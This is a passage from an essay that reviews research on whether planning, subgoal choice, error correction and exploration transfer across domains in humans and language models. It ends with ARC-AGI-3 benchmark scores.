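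Only the description changes, and a person usually writes it. That person has to decide which facts matter, list the available actions, and get their effects right. If the description omits that the office closes at midnight, the guest's plan can follow correctly from it and still leave her outdoors all night. In research, writing the description is often the difficult part. Hodgkin and Huxley could have used regression to work out that they needed an electrode inside a nerve cell, but it could not have led them to the squid until somebody had noticed the size of its nerve fibres and added "use a squid" to the list of actions.

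Planning programs are good evidence that one procedure can cover many domains, but weak evidence that a person or an AI who plans well in one domain will plan well in another without being given a description of it. People also seem to know which subgoals to pick without trying 1,000 candidates. Experiments are needed to test whether they use a general rule to do this.

### How people choose subgoals

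Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning. In their example, someone has to walk from work to the post office. She rarely goes there directly, but she knows a café along the way, and the rest of the route is easy to work out from there. Going via the café may take slightly longer, but it makes the route easier to plan.

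Their model scores a plan as minus the number of steps it takes, minus the time that the planning algorithm needs to find it. Suppose that the direct route takes 10 steps and 40 units of planning time, while the route via the café takes 12 steps and 15 units. The café route scores −27 and the direct route scores −50, so the café route is better. The model also assumes that people keep one set of subgoals for all their trips in an environment, so the best set has the highest average score across all the trips they might have to make. A crossroads that helped with most trips would therefore be a better subgoal than a café that helped with only one.

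A subgoal's value also depends on how the planner searches. A subgoal at the midpoint of a path reduces the work for systematic methods, such as checking all one-step routes, then all two-step routes. It adds work for a planner that wanders at random, because the planner may well reach the goal without passing through the subgoal and would then have to keep going.

To test the model, the researchers had people navigate small networks of eight places. The icons marking the places appeared in random order around a circle, so distance on the screen did not help with navigation. During each trip, participants saw only the connections from their current place. After 30 longer trips, they answered questions about which place they would visit along the way or choose as a subgoal. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 navigated efficiently enough to be included, and together they covered 30 networks.

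Among the theories that explain why a subgoal is worth having, the one based on how much computation planning takes best predicted which subgoals people chose. A simple rule of thumb, betweenness centrality, predicted their choices even better. It measures how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places, so a mountain pass between two valleys scores highly. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as an easier substitute for working out how much computation planning would take. People need a substitute because finding the best subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task.

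The icons had no meaning, so participants could not rely on knowledge of cafés or mountain passes, and one rule predicted their choices on 30 different maps. This is some evidence for a general rule about subgoals. However, every map was the same type of task, and the experiment relied mostly on what people reported. The instructions also mentioned that setting subgoals might help, so the results are much better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of whether they would think to set any.

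Calculating betweenness exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires finding the shortest paths between all pairs of places. People might estimate it from experience, but they don't just pick the places they have visited most. When the experimenters added short extra trips to the less visited places, betweenness predicted people's choices better than visit counts did.

Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, found that a learner can acquire this preference without that kind of calculation. They trained small neural networks to produce shortest paths on the same 30 networks of places and on 50 larger ones. When a trip had several equally short paths, the trained models tended to choose the one through places with high betweenness, even though training had shown them each path equally often. The effect was small but consistent, and it also appeared on new maps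 when the models were given a list of the connections. It did not appear in models trained to wander at random or to visit every place once.

This suggests one answer to the problem of the 1,000 candidates. A learner can gradually learn which subgoals are good by practicing reaching goals efficiently, and then use that knowledge with very little computation. In these experiments the knowledge carried over to new maps, but finding the shortest path on a map is a narrow domain.

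### Experts who work forward

In physics, experts use backward chaining less than novices do, which suggests that it is not the core of skilled planning. Jill Larkin, John McDermott, Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon compared the two groups in *Expert and novice performance in solving physics problems* (1980). According to Hambrick's (1998) summary, novices start from the unknown quantity and work back to the given ones, while experts start from the given quantities and work forward.

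His example is a block that slides down a slope of length l. The angle of the slope is x, the coefficient of friction is y, and the problem is to find the block's speed v at the bottom. A novice starts with v and finds an equation that contains it, v² = 2al. The acceleration a is unknown, so finding it becomes a subgoal. The novice then finds the equation a = 9.8 (sin x − y cos x) in metric units, sees that everything on the right is given, and calculates a and then v. An expert sees a block on a slope with friction and immediately calculates a, then v.

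The novice and the expert use the same two equations, but the expert has turned them into rules of the form "if these quantities are known, calculate that one". A familiar pattern triggers the rule, and the expert often mentions the quantity without the equation it came from. This works because the expert recognises which quantities will be useful. According to *Expertise in Problem Solving*, novices respond to the surface features of a physics problem, while experts respond to its deep structure. Novices also tend not to know when a piece of physics knowledge applies.

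One reading is that people fall back on backward chaining when they lack knowledge of the domain. It is general but slow, and experts replace it with fast, specific rules. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, takes a compatible view. He accepts means–ends analysis as a general description of how human thinking is structured, but argues that the theory needs an addition to explain why people improve with practice. In his account, such rules grow stronger with use.

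On this view, a beginner's general method matters most in the first weeks in a new domain, and most of what makes someone excellent has to be learned there. There are two reasons to be cautious about this view. First, textbook exercises are routine for a physicist, who might well work backward on a problem that nobody had solved before. Second, beginners don't always work backward. Trafton and Reiser report that novices learning to program in LISP tend to reason forward, from the input data toward the goal. Those required to work backward had more difficulty than those who worked forward or chose for themselves. So even the direction of reasoning that comes naturally to beginners varies with the domain.

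### Learning short trips and managing long ones

Subgoals might help an agent like the one Ngo imagined, which reasons well for hours but not for weeks. If a long task is a series of short ones, an agent that has mastered all the short ones might already have the skills it needs for the long one.

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is true. They study policies, which are rules that choose an action given the current state and a goal. A policy has horizon generalisation if training on nearby goals makes it more successful at distant ones. They link this to planning invariance, which means that the policy chooses the same action when heading for a distant goal as when heading for a waypoint on the way there. Such a policy behaves as if it had picked a good waypoint, but it never has to name one, unlike a language model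 that writes out its subgoals as it reasons.

The proof relies on estimates of distance that obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from start to goal is never more than the distance via any waypoint. The distances needn't be the same in both directions, since it may be easier to fall into a pit than to climb out. Suppose the policy always takes the best action for goals closer than c. A goal up to 2c away has a waypoint on the best path that is closer than c. The best action toward the waypoint is also the best action toward the goal, so the policy is optimal for goals up to 2c away. Repeating the argument extends this to 4c, 8c and so on.

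Real policies lose some accuracy each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of successes that remain after each doubling, and show that if η stays at one half or more, the policy's total reach (its success rate added up over all distances) is infinite. A policy with infinite reach can still fail often at long distances. With η = 0.8, roughly what their best method achieved on a simple navigation task, a policy that always succeeds at short range would succeed about a third of the time after five doublings.

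Nor does η stay constant. The researchers trained simulated robots to reach goals within 10 metres, then tested them at longer distances. One type of network had the triangle inequality built in, and the other did not. The table gives the fraction of successes that remained when the distance doubled:

| Robot | Distances compared | Triangle inequality built in | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
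| Four-legged, in a maze | 5 m and 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 15 m and 30 m | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| | 25 m and 50 m | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Humanoid | 5 m and 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 15 m and 30 m | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| | 25 m and 50 m | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The maze results show that skill at short trips can carry over to trips three times as long, and that this carry-over depends heavily on how the network represents distance. On 50-metre trips, though, both robots were well below the one-half mark with either network.

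The theorem also requires the policy to be good at short trips everywhere in the environment. A robot that is good at short trips throughout a maze may be able to cross the whole maze, but Myers and colleagues make no claim about places unlike any it has trained on.

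## Spotting obstacles, catching errors and replanning

A plan made by regression assumes that every action does what its description says. Suppose the guest who landed at two in the morning has collected her key, walked to the house and put the key in the lock, and the key won't turn. She now has to find out why and do something about it, and a more careful plan might have avoided the problem. "Error correction" can refer to any of this, but it covers four jobs, which need different amounts of domain knowledge:

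- foreseeing an obstacle before it causes a failure
- noticing that a step has failed
- finding the cause
- repairing the plan.

A planner can start looking for obstacles by asking what could go wrong with each thing the plan relies on. Anyone can ask this question, but the answers depend on the domain, so experience in it helps. For example, someone who has rented out rooms may know that hosts sometimes hand over the key to the street door but forget the key to the flat.

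Noticing a failure can also follow a general rule, which is to compare what happened with what the plan predicted. A STRIPS planner, for example, can check after each action that the facts the action should add are now true. The guest needs no expertise to see that her door is still shut. Other failures are harder to notice without knowledge of the subject. If an electrode in a resting nerve cell reads zero volts, something is wrong, but a student who doesn't know that the inside should be tens of millivolts below the outside may write down the zero and carry on.

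Finding the cause usually takes the most knowledge of the particular situation. The key may belong to another door, or the lock may turn only if she pulls the door toward her. The student with the electrode has to think of a dead cell, a broken tip and a loose wire before testing for any of them. "Change one thing at a time" is good advice in both cases, but listing the things to change requires knowing about the lock or the electrode.

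Repair needs less. Once the planner knows the cause, it can correct its description of the situation and run the same planning procedure again.

### The arithmetic of long plans

Let p be the chance that a step fails, and r the share of failures that the planner catches and repairs. A step ruins the plan only if it fails and the planner doesn't fix it, which has probability p(1 − r). A plan with n steps therefore succeeds with probability

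(1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

The table shows what this means when one step in 100 fails:

| Share of failures repaired (r) | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length of plan with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5 | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.9 | 90% | 693 steps |
| 0.99 | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Repairing half of all failures only doubles the length of plan a planner can manage. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 99% makes that length ten times longer, so the few failures that still get through matter a great deal in long projects.

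Foreseeing obstacles lowers p. To repair a failure, the planner has to notice it, find its cause and fix the plan, so r is the product of the success rates for these three jobs. If each rate is 97%, r is about 0.91. If the planner then moves to a domain where it finds the cause only 30% of the time, r falls to about 0.28, even though it notices failures and fixes plans as well as before.

A planner will probably make more mistakes in an unfamiliar domain, because it lacks local facts. If p, the chance of a mistake at each step, triples from 0.01 to 0.03 while r, the chance of correcting a mistake, stays at 0.9, the planner still completes 100 steps 74% of the time. If r falls to 0.3, that drops to 12%. A general error-correction skill would therefore have to keep r high in domains the planner doesn't know. A high r in a familiar domain could instead come from remembering a remedy for each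 common failure.

Gillen and Barnett argue in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* that an AI that does new science can't rely on memory alone. Working out every remedy in advance would take a huge amount of computation, and the stored remedies would be useless against a new class of obstacle. Waiting for each obstacle and then computing a way around it takes less computation. This is a good argument that such an AI must do some repair on the spot. It gives less reason to expect a high r everywhere, because the AI has to understand an obstacle before it can compute a way around it. Gillen and Barnett accept that robustness comes in degrees, and give the example of a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but can't get up after a fall.

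The formula also treats steps as independent. It assumes that every repair uses no resources and comes in time, which is false for a surgeon who discovers a wrong incision an hour later. It leaves out false alarms, in which the planner changes a step that was already correct.

It is also hard to measure r from success rates alone. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) consider the case where r is zero and point out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. In one of their tests, models had to look up numbers in a list and add them in a single reply. With the total right at least 80% of the time, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. By the formula, GPT-5 had about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps and Claude about one per 1,900. But GPT-5's figure would be the same if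 it made one error in 10,000 steps and never corrected itself, or made one in 100 and corrected 99% of them.

The same ambiguity affects a trend that Sinha and colleagues discuss. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. Either fewer mistakes or better recovery from them would produce this trend. Only better recovery would be evidence for the skill at issue here, and only in software tasks.

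### Mending a plan or starting again

In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved that, for problems in the STRIPS format, changing an old plan is no easier in the worst case than making a new one. Reusing a plan is therefore not always easier, even though it seems obviously quicker to keep the five confirmed beds and find eight more when the owner of the eight-bed house cancels.

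This holds even when the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact. If a planner could always adapt its plan quickly to one extra goal, it could start with an empty plan and no goals, then add the goals one by one, adapting the plan each time. It would then solve every planning problem quickly, which Bylander's result makes very unlikely.

Trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make the work harder still. Nebel and Koehler show that for some types of problem, a program can find a new plan quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one that keeps as many of the old steps as possible. The organiser might be able to book 13 rooms in one hotel with a single phone call, but keeping the five beds would mean finding eight more nearby for the same nights.

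It can still make sense to keep the five beds, because the hosts may have turned away other guests and the organiser may have paid them. Nebel and Koehler therefore distinguish two aims. Someone who reuses a plan to save effort should keep only the parts that help, while someone who changes a plan already under way may accept extra effort to disturb fewer commitments.

Experience has another drawback, because a planner with many old plans has to find the right one. Nebel and Koehler proved that finding the closest match is hard even in the blocks puzzle, if the goal contains several stacks. Making a plan for that puzzle from scratch is easy if the plan needn't be the shortest. A planner that always looked for the closest match could therefore take longer to find it than to solve the problem from scratch.

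These are worst-case results, and adapting old plans often works. In manufacturing, for example, people plan the production of new products by modifying plans for similar ones, which saves a lot of effort because similar designs need similar plans. An old plan is much less useful where a small change in the problem can require a completely different plan. A program can use the same repair procedure in every domain, but how much this helps compared with planning from scratch depends on the domain.

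### Error signals in the brain

People often know that they have pressed the wrong button before anything on the screen shows it. Fu and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex*, studied whether the brain uses the same neurons to notice such mistakes in different tasks. According to Caltech, where some of the researchers worked, the team recorded individual neurons in 34 patients who had thin electrodes in their brains while doctors assessed them for epilepsy surgery. Such recordings are rarely possible in humans.

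The patients did two tasks. In the Stroop task, they saw a word such as "red" printed in green and had to name the colour of the ink. In the other, they saw three digits, one of which differed from the other two, and had to press the button numbered with that digit. If the digits are 1 1 2, the correct button is 2, but the digit's position on the right can prompt a press of the third button, and the neighbouring 1s can prompt a press of the first. Together, the tasks involve three types of conflict, caused by a word's meaning, a digit's position and its neighbours.

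Some neurons signalled errors, some signalled conflict, and some tracked how likely conflict was. Neurons that responded in only one task were mixed in the same region with neurons that responded in both. As a result, a brain area could decode the overall pattern of activity in one way to detect an error in either task, and in another way to get details specific to the task. Activity after each trial also helped update the estimate of how likely conflict was on the next one.

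According to the science magazine Cosmos, the general signal indicates that something went wrong and helps people do new tasks with little instruction, while the specific signal indicates what went wrong and helps them perfect a particular skill. On this account, people notice failures through a mechanism that is partly shared across tasks, but finding the cause depends more on the particular task.

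The experiment is good evidence that the two tasks share part of a mechanism, at least in the sense that the same neurons respond in both. It doesn't show that practice at one task improves error detection in the other. Errors are also easy to notice in both tasks, because each has a simple rule and the patient knows the right answer a moment after pressing the wrong button. The student with the electrode can't catch an error this way, because she doesn't know what the right reading would be.

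Other studies have found less overlap. *Cognitive Control*, a review of the research, describes an experiment with three conflict tasks that also used electrodes inside the skull. The researchers could detect conflict from brain activity within each task, but the activity patterns that identified it in one task did not identify it in the others. The study measured the combined activity of many neurons, so it might have missed a shared signal carried by a few of them. The review also explains why both general and task-specific signals might be useful. A general signal can raise attention or effort in any task, while a specific one can indicate which of many possible adjustments to make.

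*Twisting tongues to test for conflict-monitoring in speech production* compared the error-related negativity, a brain signal that follows mistakes, in a tongue-twister task and a button-press task. The strength of a person's signal in one task did not correlate with its strength in the other, possibly because people monitor the two types of error separately. But the speech errors varied in timing and there were fewer of them to average, and either problem could hide a real correlation.

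### Language models and their own mistakes

Researchers can test a language model's error correction more directly, because they can edit what it has written and see what it does next. The early results were poor. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds. GPT-4 got 95.5% of a sample of school mathematics problems right at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

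In a second version of the test, the researchers stopped the process as soon as an answer was correct, so a model never revised a right answer. GPT-3.5 then rose from 75.9% to 84.3% in mathematics and from 75.8% to 89.7% on common-sense questions. Guessing could account for most of the common-sense gain, because those questions have five options, and a model that knew its first answer was wrong and guessed twice among the rest would reach about 88%. Guessing can't explain the gain in mathematics, where the model must have corrected some real mistakes after an outside check found its answers wrong.

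Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The models' scores fell because of false alarms, which the reliability formula ignores. Only 4.5% of GPT-4's mathematics answers were wrong, so changing one correct answer in 20 to a wrong one would lower its score more than fixing every error could raise it. These results apply to models from 2023, before AI companies widely trained models to write out long working before they answer. Models trained this way, called reasoning or thinking models, do much better on later tests.

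A model's uncorrected mistakes can also make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then gave them one word per turn and told them to keep a running total. The models had all the facts and the plan, so they only had to carry out the steps. Most of them got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without thinking first.

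To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation record so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They then checked whether the model added the next number correctly to whatever total it had, so that they didn't count an old mistake twice. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they too got worse when it did. In the formula, p rises when failures go unrepaired. A planner that rarely catches its mistakes will therefore do worse than the formula predicts, especially in an unfamiliar domain, where it makes more of them.

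Qwen3's thinking versions did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the text in the same style. It may also be because the test removed their earlier working from the record, so they considered each turn afresh. Their working didn't refer back to the old answers, which suggests they avoided the influence of past mistakes without noticing them. Telling models to check their previous total was less effective, and some of the thinking models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

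Keeping a running total is very different from carrying out a real project, so Sinha and colleagues also looked at failed attempts from three tests of AI agents, which other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something similar happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which asks questions that need research and tools, 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one WebShop attempt, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. In some of the other failures, the agent noticed a problem but blamed the wrong cause because of what it had written earlier. The percentages are rough because Sinha's team judged each case from its annotation, but they suggest that agents get stuck in similar ways even when the facts and actions are quite different.

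In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) investigated whether models miss their own mistakes because they lack the knowledge to correct them. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. The model explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when the error was in its own reply, it stopped without correcting it.

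Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but only 28% when the same error is its own, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models that weren't trained to reason at length. It was about the same, 62.8%, on tasks such as logical deduction and keeping track of objects. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it, like Schoenfeld's student who had the list of strategies in front of her and went straight to algebra.

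The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui planted, so it doesn't measure the share of everyday errors that models could fix. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes in a user's message, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to find the rest.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with a user's. Tsui attributes this partly to their training data. In the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no phrases such as "Wait" or "Hold on", compared with 30 and 170 in two sets written by reasoning models.

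To test this explanation, Tsui trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,306 examples that included such corrections. More than 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics, but the blind spot shrank on mathematics too, falling from 97% to 35% on school problems. This is evidence that the habit of rechecking earlier work can carry over from one subject to another, although it comes from a single small model.

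The hardest problems in the study contained real mistakes from earlier models' solutions. Training cut the blind spot on these problems from 89% to 21%, but the trained model still reached the right answer only 23% of the time when the error was in its own reply, and 30% of the time when the same error was in the user's message. The training made the model much more likely to reconsider its work, but it still could not solve most of these problems, wherever the error appeared.

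## Gathering information and exploring

A planner that doesn't know enough to fix a problem can sometimes get the information it needs. The guest whose key won't turn can phone her host, and the student whose electrode reads zero can try it in a cell she knows is alive. This takes time, though, and neither can check everything. Decision theory has an exact way to judge which questions are worth asking.

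### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much the expected result improves when one learns something before choosing:

value of information = expected result of choosing after the test − expected result of the best choice without it.

Suppose two roads lead over a mountain, and a landslide has blocked one of them. A driver thinks road A is open with probability 0.6 and road B with probability 0.4. Taking the open road is worth 100 to her, and taking the blocked one is worth 0. If she has to choose without learning more, she should take A, which gives her 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average.

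She could phone a petrol station first. The attendant names the open road correctly 80% of the time, whichever road it is. The table gives the probability of each case:

| | Attendant names A | Attendant names B |
|---|---|---|
| A is open | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| B is open | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Whichever one he names is more likely to be open (0.48 against 0.08 if he names A, 0.32 against 0.12 if he names B). The driver should follow his advice, and she will be right with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8. Her expected result rises from 60 to 80, so the call is worth 20, and she should make it if doing so lowers her result by less than that. Calling an attendant who was always right would be worth only 40, because she can't do better than 100.

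A test is useless if no result could change the choice. If the driver had started 90% sure of road A, she would still think A more likely after the same attendant named B (0.18 against 0.08). She would take A whatever he told her, so she would gain nothing by calling. The questionnaire about mattresses was useless to the organiser with 13 guests for the same reason.

The calculation is the same for a doctor choosing between two treatments, but the doctor has to know which tests exist, how often each one is wrong and how common the disease is. Similarly, the driver cannot estimate the value of calling a petrol station she has never heard of. As with regression, someone who knows the domain has to describe the problem.

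People also misjudge which facts are useful. In *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand* (2023), participants could ask about one attribute of a situation before judging its total payoff. They tended to ask about attributes that were valuable but revealed little about the total, even when this lowered their rewards. A valuable attribute can reveal little if, for example, its value is nearly the same every time.

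### Exploring and exploiting

The phone call gives the driver nothing but information. Often, though, the only way to learn about an option is to choose it, which means giving up the reward from the best option known so far. Exploiting means choosing the option that looks best so far, and exploring means trying another one to learn about it.

How much a planner should explore depends on how long it can use what it learns. Suppose lunch at someone's usual café is worth 6 to her, and lunch at a new café is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8, which averages 5. If this is her last lunch in town, she should go to the usual café. If she has ten lunches left, she can try the new café once and then keep going to whichever is better. The first lunch is worth 5 on average, and each later one is worth 7, because half the time she has found an 8 and half the time she goes back to her 6. That makes 5 +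 9 × 7 = 68, compared with 60 if she never explores. With two lunches left, the two strategies tie at 12.

Psychologists study this trade-off with bandit tasks, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A participant chooses repeatedly between a few options with unknown payoffs and tries to earn as much as possible. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) distinguishes directed exploration from random exploration. Directed exploration means seeking out the options one is least certain about, while random exploration means choosing less predictably when one is less certain overall.

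Upper confidence bound (UCB) is a well-known rule from computer science for directed exploration. It scores each option by adding a bonus of √(2 ln N / n) to the option's average payoff so far, where N is the total number of choices made and n is the number of times that option was chosen. Suppose the diner rates her lunches from 0 to 1. She has eaten at her usual café 16 times, with an average of 0.7, and at a noodle bar 4 times, with an average of 0.5. The bonuses are 0.61 and 1.22, so the scores are 1.31 and 1.72, and under UCB she should go to the noodle bar next. The noodle bar's bonus shrinks each time she eats there.

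The UCB rule requires no knowledge of food, so it is another clear case of a shared procedure. But it can waste many visits because it treats every option as unrelated to the others. Someone who knows that two restaurants belong to the same chain can learn about both from one visit.

### Are good explorers good everywhere?

Some evidence suggests that people use a similar procedure in tasks that look different. In one experiment in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, 150 people did bandit tasks with two, three or four options. A model based on animal foraging, in which people decide whether to leave their current option, fitted their choices better than a standard model in which they compare all the options. Its advantage grew with the number of options. But even if two tasks require the same procedure, people who do well at one may not do well at the other.

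von Helversen, Mata and colleagues (2018), in *Foraging, exploration, or search?*, had 261 people do three tasks, each in two versions. The participants fished in several ponds, hired someone from a pool of applicants and played a bandit task. According to *Self-guided transitions and creative idea search*, the measures of exploration were the number of ponds people visited, the share of applicants they considered before accepting one, and how often they switched between options in the bandit task.

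Von Helversen and colleagues found no single factor that accounted for much of the variation in all three tasks. A general tendency to explore should have produced one. However, people who explored a lot in one version of a task also did so in the other version. The best-fitting model had three correlated factors. Oddly, people who considered more applicants tended to switch less in the bandit task.

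Small studies of this question have produced contradictory results. *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* (Anvari, Billinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two tasks with very similar structures. In the sampling task, people try out options for as long as they like before making a choice that counts. In the observe-or-bet task, they either watch which light a machine turns on or bet on it. An earlier study of 56 people found a correlation of −0.33 between exploration in the two tasks, while Anvari and colleagues' pilot study of 38 people found +0.44.

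Their main study was much larger, with 678 people, five behavioural tasks and four questionnaire measures. The correlation between sampling and observe-or-bet was reliably below 0.2. The only significant correlations between behavioural tasks were 0.17 and 0.23, both between a bandit task and a game in which players search among combinations of attributes. A correlation of 0.2 means that behaviour in one task accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. When 254 of the participants repeated the tasks a month later, the correlation between their earlier and later behaviour in each task was between 0.44 and 0.69. Measurement error therefore can't easily explain the weak correlations between tasks. People seem to have a separate, stable habit of exploration for each task.

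Witte and colleagues gave 236 people three bandit tasks and found more in common between tasks. How often people switched options correlated between tasks at 0.36 to 0.49, about as high as the correlations between three working memory tests. Directed exploration was less consistent. It correlated at 0.39 between two of the tasks, but only at 0.12 and 0.17 between those two and the third, the Horizon task.

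After simplifying their models of people's choices, Witte's team extracted two factors that the bandit tasks shared. One was directed exploration, though it came mostly from a single task. The other was how closely people's choices followed expected rewards, which was very stable over six weeks, with a correlation of 0.78. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, which covers about 550 people and a wider range of reward tasks, also reports a separate factor for this kind of consistency. This consistency may partly reflect general ability, since it correlated at 0.37 with working memory in Witte's study, and remembering each option's past rewards helps in any bandit task.

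Witte and colleagues suggest that they found shared factors where Anvari's team did not because all three tasks they used were bandits. If so, their result is about near transfer at most. Jach, Cools and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure*, used a wider set of nine tasks with 820 people and also found shared structure, in their case a single scale from directed to random exploration. The shared structure therefore differs between the two studies.

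All these studies are also limited because they mostly measure how much people explore, not how well. A skilled explorer should explore a lot in some tasks and hardly at all in others. In the Horizon task, for instance, Witte's team found that, with the payoffs they used, trying the less familiar option would never have changed which option looked better. The information was therefore useless, and the people who ignored it were right. Weak correlations are good evidence against a general tendency to explore, but much weaker evidence against a general skill at judging when exploring is worthwhile. Researchers could test for that skill by measuring how close each person comes to the best possible amount of exploration in each task.

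### Training language models to explore

Researchers can train a language model on some exploration tasks and test it on others, which tests transfer more directly than correlating people's scores on different tasks. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that language models could do badly even at simple bandit tasks.

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, tried to teach a model to explore in general. They built ten groups of text-based tasks in which the model has to gather information to succeed:

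- guessing games: twenty questions, guess my city, Wordle and Mastermind
- conversations: a customer service case and a murder mystery
- grid games: Battleship and Minesweeper
- a puzzle about cellular automata, in which the model infers the rule that turns one row of cells into the next
- a bandit task, in which the model has 20 tries and then names the option with the best average payoff.

The model was Llama-3.1-8B, the same small model that Tsui trained to recheck its work. It attempted most training tasks 20 times, with settings that made its play more varied. The researchers then paired the best attempt, which succeeded in the fewest turns, with a randomly chosen worse one. They trained the model to imitate the best attempts and prefer them to the worse ones. No expert had to demonstrate how to explore, but the model had to succeed occasionally by itself to produce attempts it could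 imitate.

After training on about 22,500 attempts from all ten groups, the model's success rate rose by an average of 47% relative to its original value. An increase of that size would raise a 40% success rate to about 59%. The model also needed fewer turns, which suggests it was asking better questions. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following hardly changed.

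To test transfer, Tajwar's team trained the model on nine groups of tasks and tested it on a tenth that it had never seen. On the bandit task, its success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. It also improved on the other held-out groups they report, though only minimally on Mastermind. They accept that performance on some new types of task might not improve, or might even get worse, and hypothesise that training on more groups would help.

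This is evidence of a transferable skill, because facts about cities or five-letter words don't help in a bandit task. But all ten groups are short text games with a clear goal and a limited number of turns, so they share more than the need to explore. In the games run by ordinary programs, including the bandit task, the researchers also counted a badly formatted answer as a failure. Some of the gain could therefore come from the model learning to format its answers rather than to choose what to find out. Every task was also built to reward gathering information, unlike the mathematics, programming and tool-use problems that AI companies commonly use for reinforcement learning.

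Training a model this way also poses an exploration problem, because the researchers can't tell how much the model will learn from a type of task without spending training time on it. In a separate experiment with twenty questions, they used UCB, the same rule as in the diner example, to decide whether to practise on easy, medium or hard topics. After three rounds, the model's success rate was only 1.4% higher than with topics chosen at random.

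A later approach, meta-reinforcement learning, has the model make several attempts in the same environment and rewards it for the whole series. The model can use what it learned in earlier attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately, so a failed attempt gets no reward even if it reveals a lot. Suppose a cautious strategy wins 30% of the time on each of two attempts, while an exploratory one wins 10% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. The cautious strategy does better on the first attempt, but over both attempts the exploratory strategy wins an average of 0.7 games and the cautious one 0.6.

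*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) compares the two kinds of training on Minesweeper. The model trained with meta-reinforcement learning won more often, and its play remained more varied. This is evidence that a model explores more when it has future attempts in which to use what it learns. A comparison within Minesweeper can't show whether the habit carries over to other domains.

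### Games without instructions

Games whose rules and goal the player has to discover are a harder test of general exploration. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of such games. They are turn-based grid puzzles that require no knowledge of language or culture. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, lists four abilities that the benchmark tests: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning and carrying out a path to it. People can solve all of the games.

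The score measures efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize had ten people play each game for the first time and took the second-best as the baseline. For each level that a model solves, it receives

(human actions ÷ model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes. If the baseline player needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The square is there to penalise models that try everything until something works. It also means that a score of 63% needn't mean that the model solved 63% of the levels. A model that solved every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would get about the same score.

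At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The table shows how quickly that changed, using ARC Prize's own tests:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

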